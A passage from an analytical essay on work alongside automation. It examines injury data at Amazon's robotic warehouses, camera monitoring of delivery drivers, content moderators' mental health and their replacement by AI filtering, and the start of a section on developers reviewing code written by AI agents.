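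This split fits a job in which robots do the hauling and people reach for things quickly all day.

The researchers used the busy seasons around Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, to test whether the pace was to blame. Warehouses also bring in new people and lengthen shifts at those times, which could increase injuries of every kind. So the researchers compared sprains and strains, which tend to come from overuse, with cuts, fractures and bruises. When orders peaked, sprains and strains increased relative to the other injuries, more so at robotic centers than at traditional ones. Inexperience and long hours alone don't easily explain that, since they should cause more cuts and bruises too.

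The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic centers described the job as "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (an older fulfillment center). They also reported having to pick two or three times as fast in some cases, and some said they burned out or "zoned out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical, but their posts match the injury records in showing that the work had become lighter and more repetitive.

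### What counts as a serious injury

Reveal seems to have found the opposite in internal records it obtained for more than 150 Amazon warehouses, covering 2016 to 2019. At the most common type of fulfillment center, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at sites with robots than at sites without them. The Strategic Organizing Center's figures for 2019, which Anway quotes, show a rate of 7.9 per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% above the rate at the others.

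Much of this conflict comes from the definitions.

| What happened to the worker | Burtch and colleagues | Reveal and the Strategic Organizing Center |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least a day of work | Severe | Serious |
| Stayed at work on restricted or different duties | Non-severe | Serious |
| Needed more than first aid but kept the same duties | Non-severe | Not serious |

Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries that keep people at home and 100 that put them on lighter duties. If robots change these numbers by the percentages that Burtch and colleagues found, there will be 60 of the first type and 177 of the second. A 40% fall in severe injuries therefore becomes an 18% rise in serious injuries when the definition includes both types.

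But the definitions don't explain the whole difference. For the combined total to rise by 50%, the less severe injuries would have to outnumber the severe ones by more than three to one at traditional warehouses, and across all Amazon's facilities in 2020 the ratio was only about 1.5 to one. Different methods may explain the rest. Reveal and the unions compared average rates, while Burtch and colleagues used statistical models and included 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the work. Robotic warehouses may also have been busier or had more new staff.

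"Non-severe" is a misleading name for some of these injuries. Amazon's filings for 2024 list 29,070 light-duty cases and about 1.69 million days of restricted or transferred work. That is roughly 58 days per case, although some of those days were for people who had also missed work. The category also depends on what the employer does after the injury. A picker with a strained back becomes a light-duty case if the warehouse finds a suitable job, and a lost-time case if it doesn't. A company that gets better at finding such jobs will report fewer severe injuries even if just as many workers are hurt.

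Reveal's investigation found that Amazon's overall injury rate rose each year from 2016 to 2019 and was higher at warehouses with robots. Doctorow cited it when he wrote that injury rates had risen every year in proportion to the degree of automation. But Reveal compared warehouses with and without robots, which can't show whether injuries rise in proportion to automation. The robots also seem to have reduced the injuries that keep people off work.

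In 2019 and 2020, according to The Information, injury rates were higher at Amazon's delivery stations, the small hubs where vans pick up parcels, than at its fulfillment centers, so the robotic sites were not the most dangerous. Doctorow could fairly have said that robots, at the work rates Amazon required, replaced some severe injuries with a larger number of strains.

### Robots without a higher quota

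Amazon raised its quotas when it brought in robots, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two using its records. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, studied another American online retailer, where robots did not come with higher quotas. He surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 of its warehouses, some with robots, some with conveyor belts and some with carts that pickers pull by hand. Neither the company's productivity standards nor its workers' output differed significantly among the three types of warehouse.

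Workers at the robotic sites reported roughly the same physical demands as those at the cart sites. But they had less say in how they worked and less chance to use or develop skills. They also got less support from supervisors and colleagues, worried more about losing their jobs, and were less satisfied and more inclined to quit. Their answers closely resembled those from the conveyor sites. An employee who developed training materials told Kowalski that a picker could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, while the other methods took several weeks to learn.

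The retailer used two types of robot. One travels around the warehouse with the picker, and the other brings shelves to a fixed station, as at Amazon. People who worked with the second type were more alienated and less satisfied than those who worked with the first. They also reported heavier physical demands, so standing at a station may cause some strain even without a higher quota.

Kowalski's results suggest that the quota causes much of the physical harm at Amazon, while the station makes the job lonelier and duller at any speed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the retailer chose which warehouses got robots and Kowalski had no earlier survey of the same workers. He found little sign that it had chosen warehouses where the jobs were already worse.

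### Soteria and Elderwand

Amazon itself has also studied the connection between speed and injuries. The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, investigated the company for 18 months, and its majority staff described two internal projects in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024).

The first, Project Soteria, began in 2020. That year Amazon eased productivity pressure to make room for pandemic precautions, and injury rates fell sharply. Soteria's researchers looked for the causes of warehouse injuries and recommended changing the rules on time off and on discipline for slow work. According to the committee, Amazon's leaders rejected this and told the team to look instead for ways to maximize productivity without increasing injuries. They also had another internal team review the findings, and that team blamed the injuries on workers'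 "frailty".

In 2021, Project Elderwand estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each pick takes one movement, a picker on foot would make about half that many in a shift. Someone picking 300 items an hour would reach the limit after about six and a half hours of work, and someone picking 400 would reach it in less than five. The committee reported that workers regularly exceeded the limit, and that Amazon never enforced it because of the possible effect on "customer experience".

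Amazon replied that it never used Soteria because its own economists had found the analysis flawed. It also pointed to a case in Washington state, where regulators had cited the company for endangering workers. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the regulators had not shown that the pace was hazardous. An appeal against the ruling failed. Amazon described Elderwand as a trial of whether forced breaks would slow the work and reduce muscle and joint injuries, and said that the breaks had not worked.

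The ruling counts in Amazon's favor, since the judge heard experts from both sides. But it shows only that the regulators failed to prove their case, not that the pace was safe. Amazon's answer on Elderwand doesn't address the committee's complaint, which is that Amazon refused to limit the number of movements. The committee agrees that short breaks didn't help, but their failure is weak evidence about whether a limit would work.

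Amazon also argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as its deliveries got faster, whereas they have fallen. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, and if that is right, delivery speed doesn't measure how fast anyone picks. It also says it bases its expectations on what workers at each site already achieve. That makes the target achievable for most people, but workers who rush for fear of losing their jobs help to set it, and a rate that someone can sustain for a week may still injure them over a year.

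The committee saw only part of the record. Amazon gave it 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, while workers provided more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. The committee's 135 interviews show what happened to particular people, but don't establish how common those experiences are among 800,000 workers.

Leaked safety reports from 2019 support the committee's general account. Amazon's safety team found that rotating workers among jobs reduced injuries, but half the test sites suspended the rotation during the week of Prime Day, according to Reveal. Most of the warehouses testing a ban on using the highest and lowest shelves also suspended it before the sale. None of the dozens of safety initiatives in the 2018 and 2019 reports involved lowering the quotas. Several American states have since passed laws on warehouse quotas.

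### Is Amazon getting safer?

Amazon reports that the rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) at its American warehouses fell 39% in the six years to 2025, and that the rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work fell 79%. The Strategic Organizing Center analyzed Amazon's filings for 2024 and found 6.0 recordable injuries for every 100 full-time workers at the company's warehouses and delivery sites, only about 9% lower than the rate in 2020.

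Amazon and the unions measure the company's progress on injuries from different years. Amazon starts from 2019, an unusually bad year when its injury rate reached 8.7 per 100, according to company figures in The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). The 2024 rate is about 31% lower. The unions start from 2020, when the rate was 6.6, because it was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injuries by 2025. But 2020 was an unusually good year, in which the company eased the pressure on workers.

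The type of injury has changed more than the total, as the union coalition's figures show.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Restricted or different duties | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable injuries | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All recordable injuries | 6.6 | 6.0 |

(The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Amazon calls lost-time injuries "the most serious" and highlights how far they have fallen, but it leaves out light-duty injuries, which have increased. The Nation (2024) had already noted the same omission in one of the company's earlier reports.

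Comparisons with other companies also depend on the distinction between lost-time and light-duty injuries. In 2024 Amazon's warehouses had 1.0 lost-time injuries per 100 workers, compared with at least 1.3 at other warehouses. But they had 4.9 light-duty injuries per 100 workers, more than three times the rate elsewhere. Amazon's workers may be hurt more often but less severely, or the company may be quicker to give injured people lighter work. Amazon has also long said that its competitors underreport injuries. The Senate committee suspected Amazon itself of underreporting, because Amazon's first-aid staff were slow to send people to outside doctors. The company denies the accusation.

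Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, which is higher than the average for all warehouses. That average mostly reflects Amazon's own warehouses, because Amazon employs 79% of the people who work in American warehouses of that size. The choice sounds reasonable because Amazon's buildings in this comparison have about 1,400 employees on average.

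In 2025, the rate of recordable injuries at Amazon's American warehouses fell by 16%, while the rate of injuries that caused lost time didn't change. The improvement must therefore have come almost entirely from injuries that didn't make people miss work, the kind that robots seem to increase. If the 2024 rate was 6.2 per 100, as the union coalition calculated, the new rate is about 5.2, still around 40% above the 2024 rate of 3.7 at other companies' warehouses.

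Injuries also still rise when orders do. Amazon recorded 770 serious injuries in the week before Prime Day in July 2024 and 1,032 in the week of the sale. These are counts, not rates, so some of the increase presumably reflects extra staff and longer shifts. But Reveal's older records give rates, and the highest rates of 2019 were in the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday.

Official records probably miss many injuries. In a survey of Amazon warehouse workers reported by Matt Day (2023), 41% said they had been injured there, rising to 51% among those who had stayed more than three years. At a yearly rate of 6.5 recorded injuries per 100 workers, only about 18% of people would have a recorded injury within three years, and about 29% within five. Injured people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and some of their injuries may have needed only first aid, but the gap seems too large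 for these to explain all of it.

### Tricks and games

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines how workers in Amazon's fulfillment centers cope with the timer, which injury figures don't show. Over two years, Cheon and Erickson followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. The tracking system relies on handheld devices and on barcodes on goods and badges. Its records can differ from the work people have actually done, and someone then has to sort out the discrepancy. Workers felt that the company treated them as numbers.

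Warehouse workers responded with what they called "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system. Cheon and Erickson compare these with a game the sociologist Michael Burawoy described after working in a factory, where machine operators competed to beat their quotas. Winning made a tedious job bearable, but it also increased the employer's output. Some of the warehouse tricks likewise help both the worker and the employer, so Cheon and Erickson classify them as both consent and resistance.

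The picture of a machine's head on a human body therefore makes pickers seem more passive than they are. They have some freedom in how they work, as do the Indonesian drivers who use apps to fool their dispatch software. But a trick that makes the shift go faster may also help the warehouse meet its target, and sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens.

Amazon supplies its own games, which workers can play on the screens at their stations. The Senate committee says the games push people to work faster, while Amazon says they are voluntary and make the work more engaging for those who like them. Both claims could be true if Burawoy was right about the factory.

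### Robots in other industries

Robots have often improved workers' health elsewhere. In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) compared American local labor markets from 2004 to 2016. For each additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers, applications for federal disability benefits fell by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. Areas that buy robots may differ from other areas, so the researchers used the earlier spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict where American companies would install them.

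Fewer applications don't necessarily mean healthier workers. People with a bad back are less likely to claim benefits when they can keep a job, and employment rose in these areas among people aged 55 to 64, whose applications fell most. But studies that measure injuries more directly also suggest that robots improve workers' health. Altindag and colleagues cite research linking robots to fewer injuries in the United States and Germany and fewer workplace accidents in Italy. In South Korea, robots reduced workers' compensation claims, especially for permanent disability.

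In Norwegian factories, however, sick leave increased after robots arrived. Muscle and joint problems were concentrated among manual workers with routine jobs, while injuries were concentrated among the technicians who maintained the machines. In the United States, areas with more robots also had more deaths from drug overdoses, so fewer injuries at work don't guarantee better health in the surrounding community.

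The difference between factories and Amazon probably depends on which tasks the robots take over. Car manufacturers installed 81% of new American industrial robots between 2004 and 2016. A robot that welds or lifts car parts takes over a strenuous job completely, and traditionally works behind a barrier where nobody has to keep pace with it. Amazon's robots took over the walking and hauling but left the bending and reaching to people, and made it possible to demand much more bending and reaching from them.

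The studies also cover different people. A regional study includes people who moved to easier jobs or never took a factory job. Burtch and colleagues counted injuries only inside the warehouses, and the Norwegian study covered workers in the industries that had adopted robots. Robots could therefore improve the average health of a region while harming the people who work alongside them.

### Drivers on camera

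According to Pluralistic, software monitors Amazon's delivery drivers through cameras and analyzes their every maneuver and turn signal, and the drivers' quotas leave no time for the toilet. Doctorow writes in his 2026 book, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, that drivers must "sign into at least nine separate apps" and that AI tools continuously score their driving.

Amazon presents the cameras as safety equipment. They detect unsafe driving and give feedback as it happens, and drivers receive safety tips when they stop to make a delivery. If the behavior continues, Amazon notifies the driver's employer, usually a small delivery contractor, so that the contractor can offer "additional reminders and support".

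Doctorow contrasts these drivers with himself. He likes the system in his own car that warns him when he drifts out of his lane, and he counts as a centaur because he can turn it off. But the drivers' lack of choice is, by itself, a weak objection to the van cameras. A distracted van driver can kill someone, so an employer has good reason not to let drivers switch off a warning.

The cameras are harder to defend when the route is too long, because the driver then has to choose between falling behind and driving in ways that lower the score. The camera records speeding or a rolling stop, but not how many parcels were still in the van. Like the radiologist with 1,000 x-rays, the driver has a personal record of errors that someone else's schedule made likely.

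The data on driver injuries are poor. In 2022 The Verge's *workers delivering Amazon's packages are injured at a 'shocking rate'* reported a finding by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, that some people delivering for Amazon were more than twice as likely to get hurt as other delivery workers. Amazon points out that its rate in the courier and delivery category was 6.3 per 100 in 2023, well below the industry's 9.7. But that rate is a poor measure of injuries among its van drivers, because most of them work for contractors, which report their injuries separately. In 2021 Amazon also moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category, although the coalition saw no change in the work there.

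Neither figure isolates the effect of the cameras. Drivers also hurt themselves lifting parcels and slipping on icy steps, which a camera in the van can't prevent. Amazon's account of the system includes no crash rates from before and after the company introduced it. The cameras may well prevent crashes even if the routes cause injuries. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar routes with and without cameras, and then vary the number of parcels.

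## Content moderation after automatic filtering

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. More than 15,000 people do this for Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Detecting violations*. Platforms often hire moderators through contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines.

Like Doctorow's radiologist, moderators make quick decisions about material that software has already assessed. But moderation software decides the easy cases and sends moderators only the rest, so improvements to it change both the amount and the kind of material they see.

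### How a post reaches a moderator

A classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories, first estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, such as the one against graphic violence. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, a separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer. The choice depends on the estimate. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) said that the company's systems might remove a post when a violation was nearly certain, and that less certain cases went to people. A platform might remove every post that scores above 0.95, leave up those below 0.3 and send the rest to reviewers.

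Meta ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The moderator opens the next one, decides what should happen to it and records which rule it breaks. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that this often takes 10 to 30 seconds. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) reports daily quotas of 100 to 1,000 items, and one platform that required 900 videos a day with 15 seconds for each. Someone who reviews 1,000 items in eight hours has 29 seconds for each, the same as in Doctorow's hospital.

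Auditors regularly check moderators' decisions. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) reports that some companies expect a score above 95%. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that the decisions also become training data, which helps the software find similar posts. Moderators therefore train the software to do more of their work, which leaves them with the cases it still can't settle.

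### Fewer posts, but worse ones

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly harmless. Meta says they can now concentrate on "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content". This is a sensible use of people, but it could make the job much more disturbing.

Whether a filter reduces each moderator's exposure to disturbing posts depends on how many moderators the platform keeps. In the invented example below, ten moderators review 10,000 posts a day until a filter starts handling 9,000 of them, including 300 of the 500 disturbing ones.

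| | Before the filter | After, with ten moderators | After, with two moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that people review | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disturbing posts among them | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that is disturbing | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Posts per moderator | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Disturbing posts per moderator | 50 | 20 | 100 |

The filter reduces the total number of disturbing posts that moderators see by 60%. If all ten moderators stay, each sees fewer. If only two stay, each sees twice as many disturbing posts as before, even though each reviews half as many posts overall. The harmless posts that no longer reach them may also have given them some relief.

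The mix doesn't have to get this much worse. Meta's software is good at detecting repeated violations and obviously graphic material, so moderators may be spared some of the most extreme videos. TikTok says its technology reduces the volume of harmful videos its moderators must review, according to The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*. But the total can fall while each remaining moderator sees more. To show that filtering protects their staff, platforms would need to publish how many disturbing posts each moderator sees before and after it is introduced.

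### Measuring the harm

Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who had reviewed images of child sexual abuse. The moderators described having unwanted images come back to them, avoiding children and trusting people less. Many learned to detach themselves in the first few months, and one said that colleagues seemed to "transform into robots". Others couldn't stop thinking about the victims and looked at the material for longer than they had to.

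Such symptoms resemble those of people who help trauma victims for a living. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the early research and ways of supporting moderators, and compared their experiences with those of emergency and social workers. At the time, few researchers had measured how common the symptoms were.

Several studies have since used the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about distress in the past week. Scores range from 0 to 40, and 13 or more is associated with depression. In an anonymous online survey by Ruth Spence's group, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, 48% of the 188 moderators who completed the questionnaire scored at least 13. Distressed people may have been keener to take part, so Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey at a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators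 answered. This time 34% scored at least 13. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, but the second group was also younger, mostly male and mostly based in Asia. Company staff also sent out the link, which might have made people cautious in their answers.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 people in Africa who had moderated mainly for Meta or TikTok. Their scores averaged 21.9, compared with 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's sample. This group was in very poor condition, but the researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62% of respondents had left the job. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap is due to working in Africa.

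A high score on a questionnaire is also not a diagnosis. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues tested this in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) by giving questionnaires and clinical interviews to 19 American moderators and to 26 people with similar pay and hours who labeled data or provided technical support.

| Number of people | Moderators (19) | Labelers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD | 5 | 4 |
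| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
| Above the questionnaire's cutoff for depression | 8 | 8 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 | 7 |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 | 10 |

Five moderators passed the questionnaire's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but interviewers diagnosed only one. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in PTSD or depression between the moderators and the comparison group, and the comparison group drank more.

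The interviews found worse mental health among the moderators, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Interviewers rated PTSD symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. American diagnostic rules count repeated exposure to traumatic images at work as a qualifying trauma, so all 19 moderators qualified, compared with one person in the other group. This procedure therefore created part of the large gap in the severity of PTSD symptoms. The difference in mood disorders is based on three people and had disappeared three months later.

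Gauthier and her coauthors also surveyed 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. About a quarter scored above the cutoff for PTSD and nearly half above the one for depression. Judging by the American interviews, far fewer would have received a diagnosis. Cutoffs may also mean different things in different places. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 papers that tested such measures in related occupations, and found serious gaps in the research from regions where much of the moderation is done.

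Taken together, the surveys make it likely that moderators are more distressed than the general population. It is less clear how much of this distress the job causes, because none of the studies measured moderators' distress before they started the job.

### Content, pace and contracts

Disturbing material probably causes some of the harm. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw something distressing every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Abdelkadir and colleagues measured exposure on a seven-step scale and found that each step up was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or about 5.4 points between rare exposure and exposure several times a day. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent four hours a day or less on distressing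 content, so there was little variation in exposure to compare.

Quotas and monitoring add a different kind of pressure. Abdelkadir and colleagues also interviewed 15 moderators, one of whom gave the example of having 20 reported videos to review in an hour. If he finished early, he had to keep opening and refreshing an empty queue, because managers tracked how much of the time he was using the system. The tracking is similar to Amazon's "time off task", and the refreshing would be just as pointless if the videos were harmless. Another moderator said the company's computers blocked YouTube even during breaks, so he couldn't watch football or music after seeing something upsetting.

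In the anonymous online survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed, while those who had supportive colleagues or heard how their work helped users were less distressed. Once Spence's group took these factors into account, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. Good working conditions may protect people from the effects of the content. But distress could also make people feel guiltier about breaks and judge their colleagues more harshly, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

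Insecure contracts cause moderators trouble apart from the content they review. Many of the African moderators had moved to another country for the job, and some said recruiters had described it as translation or customer service. Their short-term work permits expired while they waited for longer ones. One man said he was terrified whenever he saw a police officer. People without valid permits also couldn't easily visit their families at home. One moderator said some colleagues learned two days before their contracts ended that the company wouldn't renew them.

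Leaving the job doesn't necessarily help. Former TikTok moderators in the survey scored 21.1 on average, compared with 17.2 for current ones. The work may have done lasting damage, or the most distressed people may have been the most likely to leave. Unemployment also seems to matter. Former moderators who had found another job scored 4.1 points lower than those who hadn't, compared with a 5.4-point difference between the lowest and highest levels of exposure, though severe distress may also make it harder to find work.

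Secrecy makes this worse. Moderators sign agreements that forbid them to discuss the job, and in Gauthier's international sample, those who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. Moderators can talk to company counselors instead, but only if they trust them. The African moderators believed that counselors reported what they heard to managers. One also calculated that two counselors could see at most 42 of the more than 200 people on a shift. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were not significantly less distressed overall. People who worried about confidentiality tended to be more distressed.

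The job isn't bad for everyone. In that survey, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Contractors could fix the problems with permits, notice periods and empty queues without waiting for better AI.

### What the legal cases establish

In 2018 Selena Scola, who had reviewed Facebook posts for a contractor, sued Facebook in California after developing PTSD. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle the case for $52 million, or about $4,600 before legal fees for each of the 11,250 current and former moderators it covered in four states. Each moderator was to get at least $1,000, and those with diagnosed conditions could claim more, up to $50,000 in some cases. Facebook also promised more counseling, and tools that muted sound and showed videos in black and white.

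Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the work made anyone ill. But the company chose to pay $52 million rather than risk a trial, and the settlement specified what a safer job would include.

The Kenyan case includes medical evidence that the American settlement lacks. Former moderators in Nairobi sued Meta and its contractor Samasource, and in December 2024 their lawyers filed psychiatric assessments with the employment court. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had examined 144 of the 185 claimants, diagnosed PTSD in all 144, and concluded that their work was the main cause.

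A doctor made these diagnoses, so they carry more weight than questionnaire scores. But the people examined had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit, and there was no comparison group. The records are one side's evidence, not findings by the court. They show that many former moderators were seriously ill, but not what share of all moderators become ill.

According to Spence and DeMarco, a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to the work.

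### Blurring the picture

The tools Facebook promised belong to a line of research on making images less upsetting to review. In 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan tested gray and blurred images with reviewers doing their normal work. They recorded the reviewers' mood, the quality of their decisions and the time they took. Showing images in gray noticeably reduced the emotional impact. Blurring the whole image made the work difficult.

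In 2020, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease tested a compromise in which each image starts out blurred and the reviewer uncovers only as much as necessary. They compared six designs with workers on Mechanical Turk and found that interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact without making people slower or less accurate. The result is encouraging, but an online experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through months of full-time work.

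Moderators with a quota to meet might not use protective tools that obscure images. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a feature that turned part of an image gray made her miss violations, which lowered her accuracy. Moderators who must score above 95% have a good reason to look at the unaltered image, even if a blurred one would be less distressing. An employer who wants moderators to use these tools could allow more time for each decision or accept a slightly lower score.

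Pleasant breaks seem to help less. In *Awe versus aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented posts, and tested whether pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help. They concluded that negative feelings built up over a career and probably canceled most of the benefit. People who had moderated for longer reacted more strongly.

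Moderators are much safer if they never see the worst material. Several moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed suggested that software remove the most extreme posts by itself and sort the rest by type, so that people would know what was coming and could take longer breaks from the worst queues. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content less than monthly scored 4.7 points lower than those who saw it daily. If exposure causes that difference, a filter that reduced each person's exposure by as much would help them considerably.

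### How accurate moderators are

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. That is at least twice the error rate a 95% accuracy target allows.

Some of these errors are disagreements. In a 2017 study of Wikipedia comments, Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon asked about ten online workers per comment whether it was a personal attack. The workers' agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Trained moderators with a detailed rulebook should agree more often, but a rulebook can't settle every joke or insult.

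An audit score therefore depends on the mix of posts as well as on the moderator's skill. Suppose a moderator gets every clear case right and agrees with the auditor on half of the ambiguous ones. If 100 posts in 1,000 are ambiguous, the score is 95%. If a filter then removes 600 clear cases, a quarter of the remaining posts are ambiguous and the score falls to 87.5%. The moderator is as good as before but could now fail the audit. A platform that improves its filter should lower the target or compare moderators only with others who work the same queue.

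The effect of time limits is harder to isolate, because platforms with different quotas also have different rules and material. But a moderator with 15 seconds can't watch a one-minute video to the end, even at double speed, so some errors are unavoidable. More experience would help only by teaching the moderator where to look.

Filtering has one advantage for accuracy. Given the prevalence effect, moderators whose queue contains many violations should be more alert to them than radiologists are to disease when they see hundreds of healthy patients in a row.

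Automation bias may also lead moderators to follow the machine's judgment. Even if they can't see the classifier's score, they know that a post is in the queue because something seemed wrong with it. The closest evidence on the effect of showing a verdict is the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and his coauthors, in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. That should be less of a problem for ordinary moderators, who mostly get cases the software is uncertain about. It could matter more for people who review appeals, because the software may have been almost sure that those posts broke the rules.

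### Replacing the moderators

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). It also planned to replace its trust and safety team in Berlin with AI and contractors. By August 2026 layoffs at TikTok and Meta had affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, and the companies had moved part of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). AI replaced some of these jobs, and others went to workers elsewhere.

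TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically. A year earlier it had put the automated share of removals at over 85%, according to Space Daily, though it may have calculated the two figures differently. The remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, and that excludes videos that moderators watched and left up. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protected the public from what the software missed. She said she had seen pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things.

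AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). Hutchinson's headline is misleading because the target was a share of the work, not of the staff.

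On average, the new systems seem to moderate content better than people. In Meta's latest tests, they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, according to Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

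Meta employees gave The Guardian a much less favorable account in November 2026, saying that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that it should have left up. Both accounts could be right. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI makes 20% fewer in the languages that account for nine-tenths of decisions but 50% more in the rest. Total mistakes then fall by 13%, even though users of the smaller languages get a much worse service. Separate results for each language would show whether this is happening.

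Some of the people who remain at Meta will write the rules and train and test the AI, which gives them real influence over how it works. Others will make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, or report cases to the police. A person who decides appeals is still a checker, and whether the job is bearable will depend largely on the number of appeals and the time allowed for each. One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). If a team loses two-thirds of its staff, its work must also fall by two-thirds to keep each person's load the same.

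Moderators who lose their jobs to AI are no longer exposed to disturbing material at work, but they also lose their pay and often their access to company counseling. African moderators who had returned home could still contact their former employer's therapists through a hotline in Kenya, but one in South Africa said she couldn't afford the call.

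## Software developers reviewing AI-written code

Unlike radiologists and content moderators, programmers can check a machine's work by running it and seeing what happens. They are also well paid, and many took up AI tools before any manager asked them to. If checking machine output can be a good job anywhere, it should be in software. Yet code review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the code. Some programmers describe the new work as exhausting, while others refuse to go back to how they worked before.

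### From writing to approving

A coding agent is an AI system that can search, change and run a program's code without a person directing each step. A developer describes the change they want, waits while the agent makes it, then reads the result, tests it and decides whether to accept it. In most companies a colleague also has to approve the change, which is submitted as a "pull request", a proposed set of edits to the main program. Two people may therefore approve code that neither of them wrote.

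Waiting for AI agents to finish breaks up the day. Some developers told METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that they often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some ran several agents at once. This can be a sensible use of time, but it can also make developers complacent, because someone running four agents has four unfinished problems to keep in mind.

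The change isn't always voluntary. Pluralistic retells a May 2025 *New York Times* report by Noam Scheiber about Amazon programmers who had moved from writing code to reviewing it under time pressure. Their managers hadn't ordered them to use AI, but had raised quotas so high that programmers could meet them only if AI did most of the work. Amazon says it treats AI as an assistant for its programmers.

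### Reading someone else's code

A reviewer has to check whether a change does what it should, and much of that depends on things outside the changed lines. Suppose an online shop asks an agent for a button that cancels an order. The new code refunds the payment and marks the order as canceled, and it looks correct. The reviewer also has to ask whether the goods go back into stock, and whether the accounting system, which another team runs, still counts the order as a sale. Someone writing the feature by hand would have run into some of these questions while working out where the code belonged. The reviewer has to think of them without that help, which can take longer than writing the code would have.

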